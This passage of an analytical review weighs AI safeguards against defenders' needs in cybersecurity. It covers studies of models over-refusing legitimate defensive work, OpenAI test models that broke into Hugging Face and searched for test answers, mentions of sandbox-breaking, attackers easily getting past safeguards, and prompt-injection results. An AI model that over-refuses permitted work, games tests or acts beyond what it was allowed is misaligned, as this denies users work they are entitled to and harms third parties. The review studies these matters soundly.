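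This does not necessarily leave the defender worse off, since in the example the time between a working exploit and full protection falls from 14 weeks to 12. Landolt and colleagues also define equal scaling differently, as both sides using the same model, even if that model has improved more at attacking than at defending. The average number of weeks a step takes is one divided by its weekly chance of success, so their estimates imply the following times for a single flaw.

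| Model used by both sides | Weeks until attacker has an exploit | Weeks until defender ships a patch |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| o4-mini | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |

The table leaves out the attacker's option of working backwards from a patch. With GPT-4o the defender finishes first on average, but with Mythos Preview the attacker is three weeks ahead. Between the two models, the estimated weekly chance of writing an exploit rises more than sixfold, from 0.04 to 0.26, while the chances of writing and testing a patch rise a little over threefold. So the attacker gains partly because the defender has extra steps and partly because AI is estimated to have improved faster at writing exploits than at writing and testing patches.

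When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview in the full game, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, but the defender's welfare hardly changes, from −13.79 to −13.22. Landolt and colleagues compare this to a Red Queen's race, in which everyone runs faster to stay in the same place.

Early access puts the defender ahead of the attacker. A defender with Mythos Preview ships a patch after 10.2 weeks on average, while an attacker who still has Opus 4.6 needs 11.7 weeks to write an exploit. With two vulnerabilities, the best early-access window for the developer is 24 weeks. Compared with immediate public release, it reduces attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27 and improves the defender's welfare by 3.48.

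Landolt and colleagues leave safeguards for future work. When they varied each probability of success in their model, the defender's ability to test and write patches had the most influence on attack success and on welfare. A safeguard against writing exploits can also slow patch testing, so it could hold back one of the steps that most affect these outcomes.

### Where the 80 to 95 per cent comes from

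Landolt and colleagues checked whether early access remained the best choice if their estimates were somewhat wrong. For each step from one model to the next, they drew 150 sets of random values around the estimates and solved a one-vulnerability version of the game for each set. Early access was best in 80 per cent of draws for the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, where the two models' estimated abilities are closest. It was best in 95 per cent for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, and the other two steps fell in between.

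The game's rules make this result likely. Attackers cannot get the new model until its release, and defenders lose nothing while they wait, so the penalty for delay is the main argument against a window. No public data show how large that penalty should be. Landolt and colleagues set it at 0.05 per week, which is in the range where a window of intermediate length is best. At that rate, a 24-week window incurs a penalty of 1.2 and gains 3.48. A weekly penalty about three times as high would cancel the gain, although a shorter window might still be worthwhile.

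The estimated chances of success came from language models. Human experts often estimate unknown risks with the Delphi method, in which they give separate estimates with reasons, read an anonymous summary of the others' answers, and revise. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) adapted this method for language models. Landolt and colleagues used that version, with GPT-5.1 playing five invented experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. The panel read benchmark results and the developers' reports on each model, then estimated how often the model would succeed at each step in a week.

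Lorenz and Fritz, who also co-wrote *The Oracle's Gambit*, tested the method on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a panel to estimate it from the other agents' scores. Panels using GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while averaging the other agents' scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. In a separate comparison about AI-assisted malware development, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one human panel's by 5 points, while the two human panels' estimates differed from each other by 16.6 points.

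*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) also offers some support. It compared simulated experts with nine human experts on a ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. *The Oracle's Gambit* needs only probabilities from its panel, which is the easier case. Still, nobody has observed how often a real attacker with a given model succeeds in a given week, so estimates of that rate can't be checked the way predicted benchmark scores can.

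The method's weakest point is that its random draws depend on how much the panel members disagreed. Lorenz and Fritz found that different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points at first and 0.5 after reading the summary, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points and then 4.4. They therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the disagreement between models. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) found that two personas, an advocate and a domain expert, made largely the same mistakes on a different task, checking claims against evidence. Using several models would help, though probably less than it seems, since *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found correlated errors in mixed panels too.

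The estimates from five GPT-5.1 personas probably vary less than those of five real experts would. A wider range of estimates would produce more draws in which the new model is barely better than the old one, and early access would probably come out best less often. The 80 to 95 per cent therefore measures how stable the answer is within this game, given one model's estimates and one assumed penalty for delay, not the probability that early access is the right policy.

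### What the disagreement depends on

Both papers support early access when selected defenders can use it to get protections installed before attackers catch up, but they make different assumptions about who else is involved.

| | Commey | Landolt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' access to a comparable model | May find a substitute at any time | Wait for the developer's release |
| Defenders | A selected group, and many others left out | One defender who protects everyone |
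| Opportunistic attackers | Counted separately | Not included |
| Deployment of protection | One random delay | Several steps, then gradual installation |
| Values used | Chosen as illustrations | Language-model estimates, industry data and chosen costs |

The value of the 24-week window depends heavily on how soon attackers can find a substitute for the withheld model. If they found substitutes at a constant rate, with an average wait of 26 weeks, they would have one before the window closed about 60 per cent of the time, and the defender's lead would last 15.7 weeks on average instead of 24. Landolt and colleagues would need to solve their game again to find the best window under those conditions, but each extra week would help defenders less than they calculated.

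Early access compares differently with public release when it leaves some defenders out. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, public release gives defenders nothing beyond what they already had from early access. In Commey's model, public release brings in many people who maintain different software and can protect systems the selected group would never reach. Open weights with safeguards were the best policy in 43.6 per cent of Commey's 2,048 combinations, ahead of a defender-first window at 31.3 per cent. These shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose. With wider ranges, permanent restriction rose from 18.3 to 32.3 per cent and almost tied with safeguarded open weights.

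The two models differ most clearly when sophisticated attackers already have an equally good AI system. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, a restricted-release window would then delay nobody and still cost the developer money, so immediate public release would be best. In Commey's model, restriction could still be better, because opportunists would not have the AI system yet.

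## Tests of how often guarded models refuse defensive work

Commey's break-even calculation depends on how much protection defenders lose to safeguards, but the 13 per cent that Commey used is invented. The closest thing to a measurement comes from a student competition, where Campbell and colleagues at Scale AI found that language models refused 12.2 per cent of defenders' requests. The two numbers are close only by coincidence, because the competition figure counts unhelpful answers rather than lost protection. An unhelpful answer can delay a defender by a few seconds or lead to the loss of a whole system.

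### The competition study

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams of US students keep live computer systems running while professional security testers attack them. Campbell and colleagues analysed 2,390 exchanges from the contest, each consisting of one request and one answer. The organisers had authorised the students' work, so the researchers counted every refusal as a mistake.

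That is mostly fair, but some requests were less clearly defensive. One student wanted to train a team for a competition with a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. The purpose was harmless, but a developer could reasonably object to a model writing such a tool for anyone who asks.

The study covered three models from 2024: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B.

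| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---:|
| All requests | 12.2% |
| **By model** | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| **By task** | |
| System hardening (changing settings to make a break-in harder) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| **By wording** | |
| With security terms such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
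| Without them | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without one | 11.6% |

A program counted refusals by searching each answer for typical phrases, such as "I can't help" or a reference to company policy. Its total combined flat refusals, polite deflections and vague advice. Scale AI's own summary, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), incorrectly calls the 12.2 per cent "outright" refusals and says the rate would rise if it included degraded answers, but according to the paper's methods, the rate already includes them.

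A phrase search also makes mistakes. One of the phrases, "could be used for", appears in many ordinary technical explanations. Three of the researchers therefore read 200 answers themselves. They judged 35 per cent to be refusals, while the program had flagged 50 per cent, and the two agreed on 80 per cent of the answers. So 65 of the 100 answers the program flagged were real refusals, and it missed five others.

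Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds, but this may not be right. They describe the 200 answers as a random sample, but half were flagged, when a random sample should have contained about 12 per cent. If they drew half the sample from flagged answers and half from the rest, applying the same error rates to all 2,390 exchanges gives a true refusal rate of about 12.3 per cent, because refusals missed among the many unflagged answers offset the false alarms. The overall rate could therefore be about right even though a third of the flagged answers were not refusals. Errors on that scale are a bigger problem for comparisons between small groups.

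### Vocabulary, authorisation and task

Models refused requests containing any of the 11 security terms on the researchers' list 2.72 times as often as other requests. However, the published rates imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained a listed term, and that these accounted for about 37 of the 291 refusals.

Campbell and colleagues sorted the students' requests by keyword and did not match them by meaning, although they call the two groups "semantically equivalent". A request that mentions an exploit probably asks for different work from one that doesn't, so some of the difference in refusal rates may come from the task itself.

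In a follow-up analysis, the researchers trained statistical models to predict which requests would be refused. Given only the security terms and any statements of authorisation, the models ranked a refused request as more likely to be refused than an answered one 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Given a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning, they did so 83 per cent of the time. These results also suggest that refusals depend on more than a simple list of forbidden words. The researchers infer that language models react to a general resemblance to harmful requests, which defensive work often has.

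Students who said they were authorised were refused more often, and a further experiment on the same tasks suggested that these statements were part of the cause. Models may have learned to treat such statements as a trick. Campbell and colleagues also suggest that a justification may signal that the request is sensitive, but they did not test one explanation against the other.

The study's highest refusal rate, 50 per cent, was for requests that combined security terms with a statement of authorisation. Judging by the published percentages, there were only about ten such requests, so the rate is based on about five refusals.

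The rates by task may also be based on small numbers. The text does not give the totals, so the 43.8 per cent refusal rate for system hardening could be 70 refusals out of 160 requests or 7 out of 16. The type of task predicted refusals little better than guessing, which would be odd if the categories with very high rates contained many of the requests. The ranking of tasks is therefore weak evidence, although the contrast between malware analysis and log analysis fits the idea that models react to how closely a request resembles a harmful one.

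### From a refusal to a lost system

Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals give attackers an advantage, but they did not measure what attackers did or how much the refusals hurt the students. They wrote in their methods section that they would correlate each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they report no correlation in the results or the appendix. The study therefore provides no evidence that refusals lowered any team's score. Even a strong correlation would have been hard to interpret, since weaker teams may ask for different kinds of help.

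A student who was refused could look up the answer, do the job by hand or ask a teammate. Because of the single-turn design, the data also do not show how often any of this worked or how long it took. Incidents outside a competition, such as the July 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face, are better sources of evidence on the consequences of refusals. The researchers tested no autonomous agents, so their warning that agents would fail silently after a refusal is a prediction.

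The competition data is also out of date. By late 2026, developers had replaced all three models with far more capable ones, and Anthropic had added the classifiers that block requests on Fable 5 and its successors. The data doesn't cover these newer systems, which may refuse either more defensive work or less than the 2024 models did.

### Comparing models with and without refusals

Another way to measure how much safety training hinders a model is to give the same work to two versions of it, one of which rarely refuses. David and Gervais (2026) did this with four open-weight models in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*. For each model, they compared the developer's safety-tuned version with one that someone else had altered to refuse less.

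The models worked as agents that could open files, run commands and write reports over many steps. David and Gervais set them 30 small tasks on code with known flaws, and ran each task five times. In some tasks, the agent had to find the faulty function or check whether an attacker could reach it. In others, it had to show that the flaw could be triggered, confirm that a patch stopped it, or write a report for the people who would fix it. The researchers also set 20 ordinary coding tasks to see whether any gap was specific to security.

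| Model | Security runs solved, safety-tuned | Security runs solved, altered | Coding runs solved, safety-tuned | Coding runs solved, altered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1 of 150 | 21 of 150 | 0 of 100 | 39 of 100 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0 of 150 | 16 of 150 | 0 of 100 | 41 of 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 8 of 150 | 3 of 150 | 1 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

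On security tasks, the safety-tuned version of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, did much worse than an altered version. David and Gervais recorded no refusals from either, and the gap on ordinary coding was even larger. In one security run, the safety-tuned version opened the right file but named the wrong function, while the altered version named the right one and explained the flaw. That difference is in the quality of the work and has no obvious connection with security, so the security results alone could exaggerate the harm safety training does to defensive work.

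A recent model that fails all 100 runs on small coding tasks is probably having trouble with the test itself. In early trials, the safety-tuned Gemma models mostly failed because they listed the same files repeatedly or sent commands in the wrong format. David and Gervais then changed the software that ran the agents to correct some of these errors, but the safety-tuned versions still did badly. Telling the larger Gemma model that it was authorised to do the work made no difference either.

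Among the other models, the safety-tuned versions did slightly better. The difference for Qwen was small enough to be due to chance. The altered Llama failed to use its tools properly in 124 of 150 runs, compared with 35 for the original, so the alteration probably damaged more than its tendency to refuse. This is a general weakness of such comparisons, because the two versions can differ in ways unrelated to safety.

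David and Gervais had decided to blame safety training only if the altered version did better on security work, the original refused or held back more, the losses came at steps that security work requires, and ordinary coding showed no similar gap. None of the four pairs met all these conditions.

The study also could not show whether safeguards hinder defenders in the work where that seems most likely. No model solved the tasks that involved triggering a flaw or verifying a patch, so safety training could not have lowered the success rate. A stronger model that could solve some of these tasks might do much worse on them after safety training.

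*Beyond Refusal* (2026) compares safety-tuned Gemma and Qwen models with altered versions on similar work and also reports mixed results. When asked whether a piece of code contained a vulnerability, the safety-tuned Gemma scored 58.4 per cent and the altered version 57.2. For Qwen, the altered version led by 56.8 to 55.7. Both altered versions were better at picking out the faulty lines, but the best score on that task was only 5 per cent. Some of the gaps reversed when the researchers described the same work differently.

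### What developers report about newer models

The paired studies test refusal training in fairly small models, so they don't cover classifiers. The main figures on classifiers come from Anthropic. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that when Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. In these cases an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead.

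The security firm CovertSwarm objected in *Claude Fable 5*, "For anyone running security work, that 5% is the job." This is possible, because if one session in fifty is security work, the classifiers could interrupt every security session and add only two percentage points to the overall rate. But the overall rate could be the same if security staff were rarely blocked. Only a separate rate for security users could show which is closer to the truth.

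Anthropic has since loosened the safeguards twice. Fable 5.1, released in September, lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also reported 60 per cent fewer false positives from the cyber safeguards, according to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model defines false positives as blocks on uses that the classifier is not intended to block, so the figure excludes harmless requests blocked by the company's deliberate safety margin. The classifiers also remained more likely to intervene than those on Opus 5, a less capable Anthropic model.

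Fable 5.2 followed in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing across three of Anthropic's products. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60 per cent and biology blocks by about 40 per cent. The overall figure covers all blocks, whether or not they were mistakes.

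Anthropic says that the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If that is true, and if users were making similar requests, then more than half of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity blocks were unnecessary. That would support the critics' complaint about the earlier filters and suggest that developers can remove many such blocks without giving attackers more help.

These percentages measure the fall in blocks, not how often defenders are blocked now. A 60 per cent fall could take a security team from 50 blocks per hundred requests to 20, or from 5 to 2. Fable 5.2 also still deliberately blocks penetration testing and exploit writing, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs organisations that need fuller capabilities to apply for verified access to Mythos.

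### What a block costs

Comparing Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1, its less restricted twin, gives an idea of how many tasks the safeguards stop a model from completing. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult computing tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which its cyber safeguards intervened. paddo points out that the tasks involve subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs, and that none involve cybersecurity.

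The size of the gap is uncertain because each score has a standard error of about two points. Anthropic's explanation also refers to "earlier, less precise" safeguards, so the released version of Fable 5.1 may lose fewer points. Still, the gap is better evidence of lost work than a count of refusals, and it shows that cyber safeguards can hinder people who do no security work. An equivalent figure for defensive tasks would be more useful here.

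Opus 4.8 may still do the job for a blocked user. The commentator thezvi argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Opus is also the right comparison, because Anthropic would not have given the public an unguarded Mythos. On this view, a defender whose request goes to Opus 5 per cent of the time is better off than one who has only Opus. This is a good answer to the claim that Fable 5 made defenders worse off than before its release, but a weaker answer to the complaint that a more precise filter would have helped them more.

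The older model may also be more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read. This is a particular worry for analysts who give models files written by criminals. According to paddo, 64 per cent of requests in one of Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 went to the older model. All the successful attacks were among those requests, and none were among the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The comparison is not entirely fair to the older model, because the classifiers had sent it the requests that looked most dangerous.

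### Judging a request by its content

Anthropic's figures suggest that better filters can reduce over-refusal, but a developer still has to decide what a filter should block. Linder and colleagues, most of them at the AI security company Irregular, propose ignoring what users say about their purpose and rating the technical content of each request on five scales:

- how much of an attack the answer would complete;
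- how much harm the attack could do, and how likely that harm is;
- how much expertise the work requires;
- how much the answer could improve someone's defences;
- how often legitimate users make such requests.

Security experts developed the scales by rating sample requests and revising the scales whenever they found two requests that received the same ratings but seemed to deserve different treatment. One of their examples is a pair of requests for help making software run automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a Cisco network device. Standard catalogues of attack techniques put both in the same class, but the experts rated the Windows request as common, fairly simple and low in risk, and the Cisco request as uncommon, expert-level and riskier.

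A developer can then turn the ratings into a rule. The strictest of the paper's three example policies allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. It would block a request to review an organisation's DNS settings (the records that direct internet traffic to its servers) because the experts rated the risk as medium, even though they thought the answer would contribute almost nothing to an attack. The other two would allow it. Linder and colleagues recommend none of the three and say the strictest would block many useful defensive requests.

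The paper has more evidence that existing models have a problem than that its own solution works. Three frontier models refused one request but complied with another that asked for the same actions, because the two requests were introduced differently. The models also refused to collect data from a website that limits automated visitors, but agreed to copy files from a company's cloud storage that were likely to contain passwords, and to erase the activity logs. These examples show that the models were inconsistent, but there are too few of them to measure how often this happens.

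Linder and colleagues report no error rate for the framework itself. Experts rated the requests by hand, and the paper leaves automatic rating to future work. The experts sometimes disagreed about how much skill a task required, and Linder and colleagues call the frequency ratings "highly subjective". A classifier trained on such ratings might refuse fewer legitimate requests than current ones, but nobody has shown this yet.

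Rating requests one at a time also leaves an opening for attackers who split an attack into many minor-looking requests. Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, and conclude that developers also need safeguards that assess a user's activity as a whole.

Campbell and colleagues recommend that models reason about what the user is trying to do and take authorisation into account, which is almost the opposite of the content-based approach. Under that approach, a student's statement of authorisation would no longer count against her, but it would not help her either. However, models can trust such statements too easily. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, and reports this among the model's alignment problems. The same tendency would probably have reduced refusals in the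 student competition. Both approaches also use information from outside the conversation, such as the checks behind verified access.

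## The Hugging Face intrusion and other reports from defenders

The students in the competition study risked only a lower score. The stakes were higher in July 2026, when models refused to help defenders respond to a real break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. Critics of safeguards have often cited the case since, but it supports only part of their argument.

### Five days in July

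Between 9 and 13 July, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems and obtained some datasets and login credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company's own AI tools discovered the intrusion. A language model was sorting security alerts, and several of them together pointed to an intruder.

The security team then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions. The team first tried leading hosted models, which run on the provider's servers. Analyzing the log meant submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face said this happened because the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

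The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. They used it to reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Because the model ran in-house, none of those credentials went to an outside company.

On 27 July, Hugging Face published a longer report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which first named the models that had refused. According to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and they "refused a large part of that work", so they presumably did some of it. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, adds that the safeguards treated taking an exploit apart the same way as launching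 one.

Some of these refusals were probably mistakes by Anthropic's own standards, since the company considers malware reverse engineering benign. But the log also contained working exploits, and a filter could easily misclassify analysis of them as exploit development, which Fable 5 blocks.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities with refusals reduced and its usual classifiers switched off, and the models had searched for the test answers. By the time OpenAI's staff made contact, Hugging Face had stopped the activity and was using open models to reconstruct what had happened.

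### What the refusals cost

Hugging Face says that its AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. This compares AI with ordinary methods, so it doesn't show how much sooner the team would have finished if it could have used Opus and Fable. Talos, the threat research group at the network equipment maker Cisco, wrote in August that the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed the response, but didn't say by how much.

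The team must have lost some time to the failed requests and to getting another model running. If Hugging Face counted its "hours" from the first attempt, the delay was shorter than that, but it could have been longer if the count started once GLM-5.2 was ready.

A company with no second model would have had to do the work by hand, which Hugging Face estimates takes days, and it might have missed things. The intruder had scrambled its messages, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets (such as passwords and access keys) that the team recovered after decoding them. The team used open-weight models, GLM-5.2 among them, to decipher most of this material, according to Hugging Face's summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). A company that doesn't know which keys an intruder has taken may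 leave some of them working. Hugging Face also guarded against this by starting to replace credentials more widely than the known theft required, which needs no AI.

The refusals probably had little effect on how far the intruding agent got. Its last recorded action came on the afternoon of Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut its network access, and the team could analyse the full log only once the attack had ended. The agent had been active since Thursday and carried out 7,677 of its roughly 17,600 actions on Saturday. According to noze, several security tools picked up signs of the agent while it was active, but the alerts were given too low a priority for anyone to connect them in time.

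Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Late alerts therefore gave the intruder much of its time inside, while the refusals mainly slowed the investigation. That delay still mattered because the team could not be sure it had removed every foothold, or tell customers whether their data was safe, until it knew what the agent had touched. The only customer content Hugging Face found the agent had accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with OpenAI's test.

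### An intruder with its safeguards switched off

When Hugging Face wrote its first disclosure, it did not know which model was used in the attack. It suggested either a hosted model whose safeguards the user had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. It pointed out that in both cases no usage policy constrained the attacker, while safeguards blocked the company's own investigation. Hugging Face called this "the asymmetry problem", but added that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

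In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who co-founded the online course company Coursera, wrote that a closed model had carried out the attack, that safeguards had stopped other closed models from helping the defence, and that an open model had provided that help. He accepts that models should refuse clearly criminal requests, but he would rather emphasise responsible use than making the model itself safe.

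Ng's order of events is right, but the case doesn't show an attacker avoiding refusals by picking an open-weight model. The attacker in this case had no effective safeguards because its developer had turned them off for a test. The public could not use the research prototype, and OpenAI offers GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards.

The intrusion also provides some evidence in favour of safeguards. OpenAI concluded in a later technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged it as unsafe. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and detecting an attack is not the same as stopping it, but the case offers no stronger evidence of what safeguards can prevent.

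*Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, by the technology services company WWT, argues that the July incident showed how capable an attacker a frontier model becomes without refusals, which is the reason for having them. But it also argues that blanket refusals on hosted models stop few determined attackers and reliably obstruct defenders. The incident supports the point about capability and, for one company, the point about obstruction. It can't show how many determined attackers refusals stop, because no human attacker took part.

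### The "safety penalty"

Talos calls the friction that safeguards cause in legitimate security work a "safety penalty". Few security teams can afford to build and run a frontier model, so they rely on a handful of providers. When a provider's model refuses, the analyst has to do the work by hand, and during an attack that lost time helps the attacker. Talos thinks this friction used to be a fair tradeoff for much better models. It thinks the tradeoff is now worse for defenders, because the newest hosted models have tighter safeguards and open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. In June, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index of AI ability on which Fable scored 60, according to *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model*.

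Talos also says that attackers don't face this penalty, but its own research complicates the claim. It studied chat logs and coding sessions that hackers had accidentally exposed. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers mostly used closed models, which have safeguards, and got past the safeguards easily. These hackers therefore faced some penalty, though it may have been small.

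Talos proposes that each organisation decide what its AI may do. Safeguards would remain, but the organisation would set them instead of the provider. Talos describes four ways to do this.

| Arrangement | How it works | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Private infrastructure | The organisation runs a model on its own hardware or a dedicated private cloud | High initial expense, scarce hardware and specialist staff |
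| Model-as-a-service | The organisation chooses a model and a cloud company runs it without adding refusals | Dedicated capacity is often scarce, and shared capacity can bring back filters and data-sharing worries |
| Hybrid fallback | A gateway sends requests that the hosted model refuses to a second model | Two systems to maintain, which may interpret the same request differently |
| Collective inference | Organisations in one industry pay for a shared model | Members must agree on rules, and may all need the model at once |

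The hybrid looks the most practical for a team that is otherwise happy with its hosted model, but the gateway has to recognise refusals. This is difficult, as the many false alarms in the student competition study showed. A gateway that made similar mistakes would send some requests to the weaker model unnecessarily. It could also miss vague answers that didn't help the analyst.

Hugging Face could switch quickly because, as Talos points out, its business is hosting open-weight models. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Hugging Face ran a compressed version, but even at four bits per parameter the model needs nearly 400 gigabytes of memory just to load. Hyperstack, a cloud company that rents out such hardware, reports that the official instructions for one common way of running the model call for eight Nvidia H200 processors. A reader commenting on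 Hugging Face's disclosure thought that four of Nvidia's much smaller Spark machines would be enough for this kind of analysis. If so, many companies could get the hardware if they planned ahead. Talos warns that buying processors can take months, so a company that starts looking during an attack may not have them in time.

Hugging Face therefore advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident. Some may be able to leave this to their suppliers. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that refusals are leading security companies to build products around several models, including open-weight models they host themselves.

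Good fallback models weaken the arguments both for and against safeguards, because a refusal hardly hinders a defender who has a fallback ready or an attacker who has the same model. Safeguards hinder defenders and attackers most when they have no fallback.

### Other accounts of blocked work

Refusals also interrupt more routine work. The day after Fable 5's release, Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM's security group X-Force, complained that it rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post" (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026, *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*). Anthropic has loosened the filters twice since then.

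Ng's *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026) describes a security review of OpenWorker, an open-source AI agent that he had released with a colleague. His team first tried Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code with Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. Codex mapped out possible lines of attack but then refused to go further, and Claude Code offered to continue with a less capable model. The team finished the review with two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

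Ng writes that he can't think of any security benefit in refusing to help people find flaws in their own code. But OpenWorker is open source, so an attacker could download it and ask for the same review. A stronger argument for Ng is that the attacker could have gotten the same help from GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 as his team did. If so, the refusals protected OpenWorker's users only from flaws that the open-weight models would have missed.

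techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes a simpler task. Its author, a pseudonymous product engineer, asked Claude Code for easy security improvements to a product. Claude Code found an oversight that needed a one-line fix, but then the safeguards stopped the work. Anthropic classifies fixing known flaws as benign, so the block looks like another mistake by the company's own standards. The post appeared ten days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2 with fewer blocks, although the engineer may have been using a different model.

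techtipsy also objects to the official solution, which is to apply for verified access. Besides passing the identity check, an applicant has to give up any exemption from data retention and wait several working days for an answer that may be no. Graham Helton, who tests companies' defences by attacking them with permission, had an easier time. Helton's *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026) recounts how Claude Code blocked a question about configuration options in Git, a tool that programmers use to track changes to code. Anthropic approved his application a few days later. He then found that the model would write ransomware, which his new access was not supposed to allow, so he ran into safeguards that were too strict in one place and too loose in another.

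A wait of a few days is tolerable for planned work, but the Hugging Face intrusion lasted only four and a half days. A company that applied for access when a model first refused its request could easily get an answer after the attack was over. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme only after the incident.

Luta Security, security researcher Katie Moussouris's firm, compares the safeguards to older government controls. Moussouris helped renegotiate international export rules on intrusion software that, as first written, would have required licences for urgently sharing information during incidents. The comparison is a good warning about rules that overlook defenders. However, the renegotiation supports narrowing the safeguards more than it supports the firm's claim that models that limit themselves are more dangerous than models with no safeguards.

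Several of these witnesses have something to gain. Hugging Face's business depends on open-weight models, and Ng campaigns for them. Their accounts are still believable because they describe specific tasks and are consistent with the refusals that researchers have measured. OpenAI, which had no reason to side with critics of itself or its rivals, confirmed that Hugging Face was using open models for its investigation.

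The accounts show that safeguards sometimes block legitimate and even urgent work. They can't show how often, because an engineer whose request goes through has no reason to write about it. Talos recommends that security teams record how often their models refuse, and if enough teams published those records, outsiders could estimate the rate across real workplaces. They still wouldn't know how often refusals stop attacks, because an attacker who gives up after a refusal doesn't publish an account of it and the intended victim never finds out.

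## What attackers actually use, and how far behind it is

Many of the attackers that AI companies caught in 2025 and 2026 were using ordinary commercial models with safeguards. Critics who say that safeguards hold back only defenders assume instead that attackers have unrestricted models about as good as the ones defenders use. Open-weight models have meanwhile become much better at hacking. In December 2026, AISI found that one matched Anthropic's Mythos 5, a closed model from June.

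### Familiar work, done faster

Most reports on 2025 describe attackers using AI to speed up work they already knew how to do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive users since February 2024, including hackers, scammers and propagandists. OpenAI saw no evidence that attackers were using its models to produce new offensive capabilities, according to IT Brew (2025).

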